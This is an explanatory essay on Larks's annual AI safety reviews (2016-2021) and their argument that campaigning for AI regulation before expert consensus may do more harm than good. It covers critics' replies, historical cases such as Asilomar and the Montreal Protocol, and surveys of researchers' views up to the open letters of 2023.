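# Larks's argument that AI policy advocacy might do more harm than good

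## What Larks argued, and how the argument changed from 2016 to 2021

Larks is the pen name of a writer who published a long review of AI safety research at the end of each year from 2016 to 2021. The reviews appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Larks wrote them to advise donors who had already decided to fund work on existential risk from AI (the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects). All six reviews also included a short argument about politics. Larks said that campaigning for AI regulation before leading researchers agreed on the danger would achieve little and would make those researchers harder to win over. Larks also thought that taking the campaign to the general public was "probably negative in expectation", meaning harmful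 on average when each possible outcome is weighted by its probability.

Larks compared the reviews to the work of GiveWell, which rates global health charities, and of securities analysts. Larks read the papers each organisation had published that year, judged what they added and whether researchers with no interest in safety would have written them anyway, and compared the result with the organisation's budget. Health charities can count years of life saved, but nobody had a comparable unit for reduced AI risk, so the rankings relied on Larks's judgement, as Larks said openly. The reviews also left out most outreach. Papers were easier to measure, and Larks already believed that progress "has to come by persuading AI researchers". A successful campaign would therefore hardly have shown up in the reviews.

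The field was tiny in 2016. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group working on the mathematical foundations of safe AI, spent about $1.75 million that year. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford spent about $1.4 million, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small group studying several kinds of catastrophe, spent about $170,000. The computer scientist Stuart Russell opened his Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley that August. Groups like these produced much of the existing technical safety research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. But a team from Google Brain, OpenAI and two universities had just published a list of safety problems that ordinary machine-learning researchers could work on. Larks knew of no earlier attempt to compare the organisations. A year after the first review, a commenter noted that it was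 tied for the most upvoted post in the forum's history.

### The argument of 2016

Larks opened with the case for regulation. AI research creates a negative externality, a harm that, like pollution, falls on people other than those who cause it. The standard economic remedies are to tax developers for the danger they create or make them legally liable for the damage. Larks added that outright rules could also be justified because the harm from AI might be irreversible, and that many people feel it is the state's job to solve coordination problems on this scale.

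Larks then wrote, "However, I now think this is a mistake." The word "now" suggests that Larks had once thought otherwise. A reader asked in the comments what exactly the mistake was, and the sentence is unclear, because Larks does not go on to dispute the economics. Larks doubted whether anyone could get good rules by pressing for them at that stage.

On technical matters where the general population has no strong views, Larks wrote, officials and civil servants make policy in consultation with outside experts and interests, who also lobby them. Larks therefore concluded that without expert consensus "no useful policy will be enacted". Expert consensus here means broad agreement among leading machine-learning researchers that the risk is real and needs action. Larks had in mind the top people at Google, Carnegie Mellon University and the Chinese company Baidu.

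Larks argued that pushing directly for policy, whether by lobbying officials or campaigning for particular laws, is not only futile but "if anything likely to hinder expert consensus". Larks thought researchers would see an attempt to have the government regulate their work as adversarial. It would remind them of what Larks called ignorant opposition to genetically modified foods or nuclear power, and they would view people worried about AI the same way. Larks feared an "us-vs-them" division like the one that had formed over climate change. This is usually called politicisation, where people take sides and judge a proposal by who backs it.

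Such a division would lose the researchers' goodwill. Larks expected that researchers who saw safety law as a burden "to be endured or evaded" would be less open to taking extra care voluntarily. The regulations also "may actually be totally ineffective". Larks could think of only one case in which scientists were fairly happy with punitive safety regulation, nuclear power, where many of the people who first raised the concern were scientists themselves. Earlier in the same paragraph, Larks had used nuclear power as an example of a technology with ignorant opponents. The two uses are compatible because, on Larks's account, people tolerate strict rules when their own colleagues called for them.

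The argument depends mostly on the claims that useful rules cannot pass before the experts agree and that campaigning makes agreement less likely. If useful rules can pass earlier, advocacy might achieve enough to justify the friction it causes. If campaigning doesn't affect expert opinion, early advocacy wastes money but does no further damage. The remark about ineffective rules supports the conclusion but isn't necessary for it. Larks also assumed, with little defense, that researchers' voluntary care is worth more than anything the law could compel. Whether that is true depends on who decides how a company builds its systems. If executives and investors decide, researchers' resentment does less harm than Larks supposed.

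Larks offered little evidence for so strong a claim. Larks introduced the account of policymaking as "my impression" and cited no study of how scientists respond to regulation. Each historical case is mentioned only once, and climate change fits the claim poorly. Climate scientists raised the alarm themselves and had largely agreed with each other, yet politicians and voters still divided over the issue. The case shows that a scientific question can become partisan, but it is weak evidence that advocacy turns experts against a cause.

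### What the argument covers

Larks's argument is about when to seek AI regulation, and does not imply that AI should never be regulated. If leading researchers came to agree on the danger, the objection to seeking rules would no longer apply, and Larks's picture of policymaking suggests that useful rules could then pass. A remark in the 2019 review gives a separate reason for waiting. Peter Cihon, in a report from the Future of Humanity Institute, had proposed writing safety requirements into international technical standards. Larks replied that such standards normally make best practice compulsory, and that someone still had to develop best practice for the long-term problem.

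Larks's harshest criticism in the 2016 review applied only to "policy outreach to the general population", which Larks judged "probably negative in expectation". Larks also called direct pressure on government a mistake and said it would probably hinder consensus, but never described it as negative in expectation. Larks did not criticize policy research, which studies which rules would help without campaigning for them. The same review praised the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford group, for nuanced work that could serve as a foundation for future policy, and commended the apolitical attitude needed to influence both parties.

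The premises are mainly about lobbying the state, but the conclusion is about talking to the public, and Larks did not explain how one leads to the other. A plausible explanation is that the public has little to contribute if officials and experts make the rules, while a campaign that does rouse the public stops AI from being a quiet technical subject on which experts have the decisive say. Elsewhere in the 2016 review, Larks made the point more mildly, calling popular outreach "quite low value for AI Risk, and potentially counterproductive if done poorly". On that wording, a well-run campaign might be harmless.

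An example with invented numbers, purely as an illustration, shows what the verdict depends on. Suppose a public campaign has a probability *p* of producing a useful rule, worth 10 units of reduced risk. Suppose it also has a 30% chance of setting leading researchers against safety work, at a cost of 5 units. Then:

expected value = 10*p* − (0.3 × 5) = 10*p* − 1.5

Larks believes that nothing useful passes without consensus, which implies a very small *p*. The campaign comes out at −1.3 if *p* is 2% and +1.0 if it is 25%, and the sign changes at 15%. With *p* at 2%, the chance of backlash would have to fall from 30% to below 4% to make the result positive. On these numbers, the result depends mainly on whether a useful law can pass while the experts still disagree.

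A commenter on the 2016 review objected that the verdict made more sense for someone who thought the world was already on or close to a winning path. The commenter argued that a pessimist should prefer a riskier bet with a larger payoff, and pictured success as including a good part of the population understanding the problem. In the example, pessimism shrinks the loss, because goodwill among researchers is worth less if it was never going to be enough. If the loss falls from 5 units to 2, the break-even probability drops from 15% to 6%. Two people could therefore accept all of Larks's claims about politics and still disagree about outreach because one of them thinks the present course is failing.

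### How the wording changed

Larks repeated the passage each year with light edits. The sentence on public outreach is the same in all six reviews, but some of the support for it changed.

| Review | Policy subjects covered | Whose consensus counts | What advocacy would resemble | Regulation of nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Technical subjects | Top researchers at Google, Carnegie Mellon and Baidu | Ignorant opposition to GM foods or nuclear power | Scientists accept it; many had raised the concern |
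| 2017 and 2018 | As in 2016 | As in 2016 | As in 2016 | As in 2016 |
| 2019 | Most subjects, especially technical ones | Top researchers in academia and industry | Ignorant, technophobic opposition to GM foods or other progress | As in 2016 |
| 2020 and 2021 | As in 2019 | As in 2019 | As in 2019 | As in 2016, but it also basically ended progress |

Larks first changed the argument in 2017, dropping the opening about externalities, taxes and liability and never restoring it, so later reviews gave the objection to regulation without the case for regulating. In 2018 Larks put the passage under its own heading, "Politics", and pointed readers to a blog post, evidently the debate between Richard Ngo and Ben Pace on the value of AI policy work.

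The 2019 edit matters more. Until then, Larks had limited the account of policymaking to technical subjects, "as opposed to issues that attract strong views from the general population". This was a large exemption, because if ordinary voters ever came to hold strong views on AI, the first premise would no longer describe how AI policy gets made. From 2019 the account covered "most subjects, especially those that are more technical than emotional", which made the exemption less definite but did not remove it. Larks gave no reason for the change.

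In 2020 Larks added a clause to the nuclear example, kept in 2021, saying that regulation had nearly stopped progress in nuclear power and that this had badly harmed the climate. Until then nuclear power had been the hopeful exception, the case where scientists led and rules followed without resentment. The new clause made it a warning as well. Larks had already argued that regulation might fail and annoy people in the process, and now added the concern that it might be so restrictive that society lost the benefits of the technology.

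Larks's own views make it doubtful that this transfers well to AI. In the same reviews, Larks described openness in developing general AI as bad, and observed that there would be "little risk or haste" if nobody did research without regard for safety. On that view, a rule that slowed such research would achieve some of what safety advocates want. Larks did mention the lost benefits of safe AI, but never weighed them against the benefits of slowing research when discussing regulation.

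Alongside the core argument, Larks also became more explicit about a general distrust of rules. In 2019 Larks looked through the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI, found no mention of existential risk, and wrote of being "not optimistic about political solutions". In the 2020 review, Larks cited European and American privacy laws as examples of harmful policy, saying that they had hampered tracking of the pandemic. In 2021 a remark on the EU's draft AI law raised the problem of lock-in, where a flawed rule persists because it is hard to amend once adopted. The passage on politics does not mention lock-in in any year.

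### The research flywheel

As an alternative to policy advocacy, Larks's reviews from 2018 onward set out a "basic model for AI safety success", called the research flywheel. Researchers identify interesting problems, which draw new people into the field. Solving some of these problems brings credibility and prestige, which attract more people, and the cycle repeats. This model appeals to donors because a single donation funds both a research result and the growth of the field.

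The model is why Larks rated technical papers so highly. In 2016 Larks called them a credible signal of quality to mainstream machine-learning researchers, whose agreement the political argument requires. Technical papers also accumulate, since a new theorem seldom detracts from an old one, while a new introductory overview tends to replace the last. Larks valued joint work with leading laboratories even more, and described one such collaboration, between the Future of Humanity Institute and Google's DeepMind on AI systems that people can safely interrupt, as "incredibly valuable".

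Larks did not say how a bigger field would make AI safer until 2021. As a growing share of AI researchers came to care about safety, they would voluntarily choose safer techniques, which workers, managers and specialist investors would also favor. "This theory of change does not operate via politicians, governments or voters," Larks wrote, but conceded that it had weak spots, naming China. Larks did not explain the example, but in 2017 had remarked on China's combination of AI research and cultural separation from the West. Norms that spread by prestige among Western researchers may not reach researchers in China.

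The field was growing, and Larks counted about 95 papers in 2017 that addressed problems on the previous year's list. But from 2018 Larks complained of a good deal of weak work, much of which amounted to "just use ML to learn ethics" and might put off better researchers. Larks wanted experts persuaded first, but their agreement came more slowly. A survey that Larks discussed in 2017 found that most AI researchers thought the argument for catastrophic risk somewhat plausible but doubted that anyone could usefully do much about it in the short term. In 2021 Larks read a newer survey of machine-learning researchers and was surprised and disappointed that they were less concerned about aligning AI with human values than the general public was.

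The externality that Larks had acknowledged in 2016 is a harder problem for the flywheel than China is. If the harm from unsafe AI falls mostly on outsiders, a company that weighs only its own interests will take too little care even when its staff understand the danger, and a careful company may lose ground to a careless one. Economists propose taxes and liability for this reason. Workers and investors who care about strangers can push companies to be more careful, but Larks gave no argument that this would be enough.

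### What Larks praised and funded

Larks favoured funding mathematics but also valued outreach to AI researchers, the audience Larks thought came first. Larks thought the Future of Life Institute, which had organised a conference in Puerto Rico and was distributing $10 million from Elon Musk, did its main work in consensus-building. It had persuaded many leading AI researchers to sign an open letter on AI safety, which a White House report then cited. Larks tentatively credited the institute with part of the cause's move into the mainstream.

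The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute is a more telling case, because much of its AI work was on strategy. A 2016 paper by its co-founder Seth Baum discussed how to promote safe AI without alienating the people who build it, and warned against talk of an AI arms race. Larks wrote that the paper had "significantly informed my own thinking", and it clearly resembles the political argument. By 2019 Larks was describing the institute as doing policy outreach to governments, and still planned to give it money.

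*Future Proof*, a 2021 report by Toby Ord and colleagues, urged the British government to prepare for extreme risks. Its proposals included appointing a chief risk officer and keeping AI away from the control of nuclear weapons. Larks judged that it did a significantly better job than many earlier policy pieces and had "a more realistic theory of change". This praise shows that Larks did not oppose all policy work. It did not contradict the warning about regulating researchers, because the report asked the government to improve its own practices.

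Larks published each year's donation choices in a simple letter-substitution cipher so that readers could make up their own minds first. In 2016 Larks planned to give to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, with a smaller gift to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. In 2017 the plan was to give significant sums to MIRI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and much less to AI Impacts, which studies when advanced AI might arrive. By 2019 Larks had dropped MIRI because it had stopped publishing most of its results. That year Larks planned to support Russell's centre, the research group Ought, the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and projects, and again the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, although its output had fallen. The 2020 choices were Russell's centre, the Long-Term Future Fund and probably the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which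 provides practical help to university groups. In 2021 Larks chose only the Long-Term Future Fund and, citing many conflicts of interest, asked readers not to treat the choice as a recommendation. Technical research received the larger share throughout, but strategy work received money in at least three of the six years.

The series ended there. Larks later wrote in a forum comment that the reviews had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work" and that it was never clear how many people they helped. Some donors had said, occasionally years later, that they had used the reviews. Larks considered the highlight to be a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, but knew of nothing specific Suleyman had done as a result. Larks has made no known statement on AI regulation since 2021, either defending or withdrawing the argument.

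## The case for starting policy work early

Few people replied directly to Larks's political argument. Commenters on the reviews mostly thanked Larks, listed papers a review had missed, or asked about an organisation's finances. Most of the case for early policy work comes from writers who took up the same question for their own reasons.

### Replies to the reviews

Seth Baum, whose 2016 paper had shaped Larks's thinking, wrote the fullest reply in the comments on the 2019 review. He started by disputing Larks's one example of scientists who accept strict safety rules, nuclear power. Baum's father had worked as an engineer in the industry, and Baum reported that many of its scientists and engineers resent the rules. He thought people overestimate the medical harm from radiation and so hold nuclear power to a harsher standard than fossil fuels. He suggested research on recombinant DNA (genes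 spliced from different organisms) as a better example, because the scientists in that field had accepted the rules.

Baum also revised Larks's distinction between technical and emotional subjects, arguing that what matters is whether an issue sways voters and campaign donors or passes unnoticed. In 2019 AI still passed unnoticed, at least in the United States, so expert insiders had an unusual chance to influence policy. Much policy coordinates developers, harmonises standards or steers the field without restricting anyone. Baum still thought advocates should consider how AI researchers would react.

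These points don't all favour early advocacy. If even nuclear engineers resent their rules, resentment is more of a risk than Larks realised. Baum's remark about unnoticed issues supports working quietly with officials, but it also counts against a public campaign, which would end the insiders' advantage.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, described some policy results in the comments on the 2018 review, to fill gaps in Larks's account of the centre. He did not dispute the political argument. With the centre's support, students had set up an all-party group on future generations in the British Parliament, as a paper by one of them, Natalie Jones, had recommended. The centre had also written briefs for the House of Lords, at its request, on AI safety, existential risk and other subjects. So some politicians would listen before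 the experts agreed. But setting up a parliamentary group is not legislating, and none of this work burdened AI researchers, so Larks could have welcomed all of it.

The longest response to any of the reviews came from Alex Flint, an alignment researcher who wrote an essay about the 2020 edition. Flint agreed with Larks on policy, and thought direct contact with policymakers was useful but broad outreach would probably do harm by turning AI researchers against the field. He disagreed with Larks about the research flywheel, a model in which good papers attract more researchers, and called it "completely wrong". He compared a research field to a company or a codebase, where adding people or code usually makes important work harder because most people can't ignore the noise. A commenter added that prestige would attract people who found the subject interesting but did not share the field's purpose,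 and that they might take it over.

Flint wanted slower growth and deeper research, and did not conclude that people should turn to politics. But if the flywheel doesn't make AI safer, waiting for it to persuade the experts has greater downsides than Larks assumed.

### The debate between Ngo and Pace

*Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work* (Ngo, 2018) describes a public debate in Berkeley between Ngo and Pace, evidently the one to which Larks had pointed readers. They discussed whether people worried about AI should go into policy. Ngo thought they should, and Pace was doubtful. They looked for cruxes, beliefs that would change a person's conclusion if they changed. They found none during the event but worked some out later. Pace endorsed the wording as broadly accurate, though Ngo admitted to giving his own side more space.

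Pace argued from heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few extreme cases dominate the average, as with wealth but not height. He thought small groups can now have enormous effects, so people should take long shots. He thought government was a poor place to find them because it is too conventional and slow to benefit from strange plans with extreme results. A newcomer may spend years climbing to a post that matters and pick up the institution's short-term habits on the way. Senior political people had told Pace about long-range plans that collapsed when public approval shifted. He said he had given policy careers only 20 to 30 hours of thought.

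Ngo replied that success is not the same as impact, because if Facebook had not won, MySpace would have. Governments operate on a huge scale and can compel people, so a single law can be one of Pace's extreme cases. Ngo's examples of government-driven successes included eradicating smallpox and developing the internet. People worried about AI already had money and ties to leading universities. They lacked popular support, but Ngo did not think it crucial for targeted measures that don't follow the usual political divisions. They also didn't know which measures to ask for, which he took as a reason to do more policy research.

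Ngo's more specific argument, about crises, came from the economist Milton Friedman, who held that real change follows a crisis and that people then act on whatever ideas are "lying around". Ngo expected AI systems less capable than humans to cause political and economic shocks within a few decades. Governments would panic, and advisers who had spent years working out what to do would suddenly have influence. *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, published by Transformer, which covers AI policy, similarly recommends drafting rules that have no chance today so that they are ready if an incident changes the politics.

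The post by Pace that Larks recommended doesn't support Larks's main worry, that campaigning does damage. Pace thought policy work was a poor use of talented people, but he never claimed that it turns researchers against safety. Ngo's position is closer to Larks's than it first looks, because he mostly wanted policy research and well-placed advisers, and Larks had no objection to policy research. But Larks expected useful law to follow expert consensus, while Ngo expected a shock to make governments act, whether or not the experts had agreed by then.

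A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work* predicted that an AI law made in a panic would be no better than existing computer crime law. The commenter shared Larks's low opinion of rushed rules, but concluded that people should start preparing better ones. Another commenter estimated the cost of serious lobbying. Interest groups spent about $3.5 billion on lobbying the US federal government in 2012, so 1% of that activity would take roughly $35 million a year and 120 lobbyists. This commenter thought that spending so much before anyone knew which policies would help "would be a mistake".

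Behind the debate was a disagreement about what was most likely to go wrong. Ngo thought researchers would probably find a technical solution to AI safety, but that it would need careful oversight, with perhaps an even chance that anyone would provide it. Pace thought a solution unlikely, but expected people to implement it well if they found it. Some numbers, invented except for Ngo's even chance, show how much this matters:

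| | Chance of a technical solution | Chance of good implementation | Chance of success | Gain from 10 points more on the solution | Gain from 10 points more on implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A view like Ngo's | 70% | 50% | 35% | 5 points | 7 points |
| A view like Pace's | 20% | 90% | 18% | 9 points | 2 points |

Policy work mainly improves the chance of good implementation. It is the better investment on Ngo's view but by far the worse one on Pace's, even if it annoys no researchers. Larks's objection would be another reason against policy work on either view.

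### Knowledge and people first

Luke Muehlhauser, who led grantmaking on AI governance at the foundation Open Philanthropy, took a middle position in 2021. He thought that few specific policies were clearly good, and that funders should first build up knowledge and trained people. A policy can achieve its immediate goal and still make things worse. For example, tighter rules in one country might restrain a reckless company, or they might let a developer somewhere with weaker rules take the lead.

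Muehlhauser was not sure that more analysis would settle such questions quickly. In the comments on his post, he said that people had privately done a fair amount of work on which goals to pursue, but that it had usually failed to convince anyone who wasn't already sympathetic. People disagreed even about whether to make governments generally better informed about AI. Some thought this would be harmful, and others doubted that it would matter much.

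Writing about careers in AI policy, Carrick Flynn, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that people should be in position before the research questions became clear, because there might be very little time left to act on them afterward.

Larks's premises allow nearly all of this, since neither study nor training involves asking the government to regulate anyone. But Larks doubted that the study would yield much, writing in the 2019 review that many strategy papers "do not add terribly much incremental value", and suspected that people interested in the field would write some of them anyway. Muehlhauser's experience partly supports this doubt. But if strategy research rarely changes minds, the plan of learning first and acting later has no obvious end point, and people who expect powerful AI soon will be reluctant to accept it.

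### Arguments for pressing now

Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, argued in December 2022 that people worried about AI had dismissed the idea of slowing it down without properly considering it. One of their reasons was that they needed to stay on good terms with AI researchers. Grace objected to treating a request for caution as a betrayal of those researchers, who would die with everyone else if the danger is real. She thought that if advocates actually fear retaliation from powerful people in AI, they should say so and weigh that risk. She also pointed out that societies often hold technologies back, citing nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning among her examples.

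Larks could reply that the argument was a forecast of how researchers would behave, and that researchers may feel attacked even by a request that serves their interests. Grace's examples of nuclear power and genetically modified food are also the two that Larks feared AI researchers would have in mind. They show that outsiders can restrict a technology without first persuading the scientists who work on it, which counts against Larks's claim that policy has to wait for consensus. But they also show that scientists can resent the restrictions for decades, as Larks predicted.

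Michael Dickens, a writer on charitable giving, made the case as a donor in November 2024. He had worried about AI for about a decade without donating directly to reduce existential risk. He now thought researchers were unlikely to solve alignment (getting advanced AI to pursue what people want) before superintelligent AI arrived, and saw an 80% chance that policy was the more promising approach. He most favoured advocacy for regulation to pause or slow AI development.

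Dickens used a rough model to compare donations to policy with donations to alignment research. In the model, a research donation makes the difference only if total spending ends up close to the cost of solving alignment. His median guesses were that solving alignment would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion, but both were very uncertain, which left some chance that the two amounts would be close. With his inputs, a donation to policy did about three times as much good as one to research. The ratio rose above 1,000 with somewhat more pessimistic inputs, and fell below one if researchers had close to an even chance of solving alignment without government help. Dickens disclosed that he had chosen policy before building the model, so it shows what his conclusion depends on but adds little independent support.

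On Larks's view, the cost of alignment research would not settle whether to fund advocacy. If useful laws can't pass without consensus, spending on advocacy achieves very little, however badly the research is going. Dickens had some evidence that politics had become more open. California's legislature had passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, which he thought might have meaningfully reduced the risk, though the governor vetoed it. He also cited polls in which the public took talk of extinction better than people with good social skills had expected. The polls don't address Larks's concern, which was how researchers would react. The bill is more relevant, but by 2024 many leading researchers had signed open letters about the danger, so the consensus Larks considered necessary already partly existed.

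Dickens accepted that early rules might be crude and hard to lift. He cited American nuclear power, where he thought onerous regulation had essentially stopped development in the 1990s, but still considered early AI rules worthwhile. In his view, even economically stifling rules are less than 1% as bad as extinction, so waiting for better ones is a mistake if the delay adds one percentage point to the risk. This argument assumes that crude rules reduce the risk, which Larks challenges by warning that they "may actually be totally ineffective". *AI safety landscape and strategic gap* has priorities similar to Dickens's, and its four top project ideas include talking to policymakers about existential risk from AI and writing legislation to address it.

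Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a small Washington lobbying group called the Center for AI Policy, argued in a 2025 series on the Effective Altruism Forum that donors fund too much policy research and too little advocacy. His group was running out of money, so he had a stake in the argument. He counted researchers and advocates by making what he called a snap judgment about each person from their online biography. He suspected the count understated the imbalance because it left out British organisations whose research applies to American policy. GovAI had 32 full-time research positions, Apollo Research 20 and the Center for Long-Term Risk 12, and he knew of no British advocacy group of similar size that lobbied Washington.

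Green-Lowe also thought that much of the research lacked the detail politicians would need to use it. A researcher might suggest that the government could require owners of advanced AI chips to register where the chips are. A usable proposal would have the Department of Energy hire three full-time staff to collect and analyse annual reports on specified chips. If politicians have to work out such details themselves, they have less time to persuade their colleagues.

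This is a good answer to Muehlhauser, because research that nobody turns into a bill may never affect policy. It is a weaker answer to Larks, because if advocacy does harm on average, a shortage of advocates is a good thing, and counting advocates doesn't tell us whether advocacy does harm. But Green-Lowe's detailed drafting fits Larks's account of policymaking, in which officials consult outside experts. An advocate who offers a committee a modest, workable clause is much less likely to start an "us-vs-them" fight than one who campaigns against an industry.

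### Two historical tests

Larks remarked that only in nuclear power had scientists accepted punitive rules, having raised many of the concerns themselves. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, likewise traces the study of existential risk to scientists' own worries, with the Pugwash conferences and the Doomsday Clock as early examples. Both began as responses to nuclear weapons, so they provide little evidence of how engineers feel about the rules for power stations.

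Recombinant DNA, which Baum suggested, is a better-documented case. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to stop certain gene-splicing experiments until someone had assessed the danger. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work with safeguards matched to the estimated risk, and to postpone the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976 and could withdraw funding from laboratories that broke them. It relaxed the guidelines within a few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

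Asilomar is a counterexample to the "only" in Larks's remark, if losing a grant counts as punishment. It also fits Larks's explanation very well, because the scientists raised the alarm and largely wrote the rules themselves. When members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977 to regulate the research by law, biologists lobbied against them, which is close to the reaction Larks feared. None of the bills passed.

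The Asilomar case weakens Larks's claim that useful policy needs expert consensus. The scientists there agreed on precautions even though they disagreed about how dangerous the research was, and some prominent biologists thought the concern was excessive. It helped that hardly any biotechnology industry existed yet, so few people had fortunes at stake.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Chemists had warned of the danger, but the rules applied to the companies that made and used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in aerosol cans and refrigerators. Atmospheric scientists had no reason to resent limits on products that weren't theirs, so the protocol is not a counterexample to the remark about nuclear power.

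The protocol does count against other parts of Larks's case. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their theory that CFCs damage ozone in 1974. American consumers soon began to avoid aerosols, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, while manufacturers still disputed the science. Governments signed the protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole over Antarctica. So public concern helped produce useful law before the evidence was complete. The first version was too weak, since it required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs, but it provided for regular reviews, and governments tightened it in 1990 and 1992. Flaws in an early rule can therefore be corrected if its drafters plan for revision.

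AI developers are in a different position from CFC makers. DuPont, the largest producer, could hope to sell substitutes, and it accepted international limits in 1986. A company told to stop building more capable AI has nothing comparable to sell. The ozone case also shows that the feelings of technical staff may matter little when a board of directors makes the decision.

### Where the two sides part

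The sides disagree first about whether advocacy alienates experts. Larks expected it to, Baum thought the reaction would depend on what campaigners asked for, and Grace regarded alienation as one drawback among others. None of them had measured the effect. Biologists fought the bills of 1977 but kept following the guidelines, which suggests that researchers can resent a law without giving up on safety. But those biologists already took the danger seriously, unlike many of the AI researchers Larks hoped to persuade.

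Larks, Ngo and the LessWrong commenter also disagree about whether early laws help or harm. Larks worried about useless rules that researchers would resent, while Ngo and the commenter feared a crisis that nobody had prepared for and the bad law that might follow. An early law looks better if legislators can revise it easily and the likely alternative is a law passed in a panic, but worse if it uses up the available political will and leaves dangerous work untouched.

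The remaining disagreement is over whether voluntary safety work will be enough, and the answer largely determines how much the other two disagreements matter. Larks counted on researchers to choose safer methods as more of them came to care about safety. Ngo thought even a good technical solution had only a 50% chance of proper oversight, and Dickens doubted that the solution would come in time. Waiting for the experts loses little for someone who shares Larks's confidence, but a reader with Dickens's doubts could accept everything Larks said about angering researchers and still think early policy work is worth that risk.

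## Whether advocacy turned experts and the public into opposing camps

Larks predicted that pressing for AI regulation would make leading researchers harder to win over and divide people into hostile camps over the issue. Before 2023, hardly anyone campaigned loudly enough to test this prediction. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, liken the movement to other elite-led efforts, such as the nuclear safety community, and contrast it with mass movements on climate change and animal welfare. From 2023, campaigners published open letters, helped write bills and paid for election adverts, so opinion before and after can be compared.

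### Researchers' opinions since 2016

AI Impacts, the group that Katja Grace founded, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. Its results for 2016, 2022 and 2023 were:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | about 15% |
| Share wanting society to give AI safety research higher priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |

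Support for more safety research rose by 20 points and then levelled off. The 2022 survey closed before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so the rise came before both the chatbot boom and the public campaigns. AI Impacts ran the next survey in October 2023, after half a year of open letters and Senate hearings. A large backlash among researchers should have lowered support in that survey, but support did not fall. Larks could reply that support rose during the quiet persuasion and stopped rising once the public campaigns began. The surveys are not enough to test that explanation, partly because the 2023 round included authors from six conferences and journals instead of two.

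Researchers' estimates also vary widely, even though the median has stayed steady. In 2023, 1,321 people answered a separate question about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 5% but their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority must have given much higher numbers for the mean to be three times the median. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a "broad consensus" in the field that the threat is significant and needs attention, and cites the 38% of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Those researchers are a large minority, so the 70% who want more safety research are better evidence of consensus, though a researcher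 can want that without thinking extinction likely.

The researchers most irritated by talk of extinction may also be the least likely to answer surveys about it. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to its 2023 survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He declined after reading the questions, and told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". AI Impacts has defended its methods in an *FAQ*, arguing that critics underrate them partly because its earlier descriptions were too terse. Still, about 85% of those invited did not take part, and the results would not show a backlash among them.

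More recent figures are scarce. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, published in November 2026, still uses the 2023 survey as its benchmark for researchers' views. Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts which risks should come first for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the Forecasting Research Institute collected experts' predictions in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Neither study can extend the AI Impacts series, because the people and the questions differ.

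A 2025 AAAI report comes closer to Larks's worry. Of the 475 people surveyed for it, most of them academics, more than 70% opposed halting research on general AI until developers could fully control it. Many researchers evidently want more safety work but reject the strongest rule that campaigners ask for. But Larks feared that calls for such a rule would make researchers less willing to do safety work, and no survey has measured that.

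### The two statements of 2023

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, signed it, as did Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and eventually more than 30,000 others. Larks had advised against this kind of public demand for restrictions on research.

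Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed this too, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with him but had not signed the letter. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose work the letter would have stopped, also signed the statement. Yann LeCun of Meta, who had shared the award with Bengio and Hinton, signed neither the letter nor the statement.

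The pause letter did not prevent leading researchers from publicly agreeing on the danger in a second statement very soon afterwards. This is only limited evidence against Larks's argument, because the second statement asked for no particular law, so people who disagreed about legislation could still sign it. It succeeded by leaving rules for later, as Larks had recommended.

The order of later events also fits Larks's account of how policy gets made. The European Union had proposed its AI Act in 2021, before either text, but the American and British governments turned their attention to the most advanced systems only after the experts had spoken. The White House obtained voluntary promises from AI companies in July 2023, President Biden issued an executive order in October, and Britain held an international summit in November.

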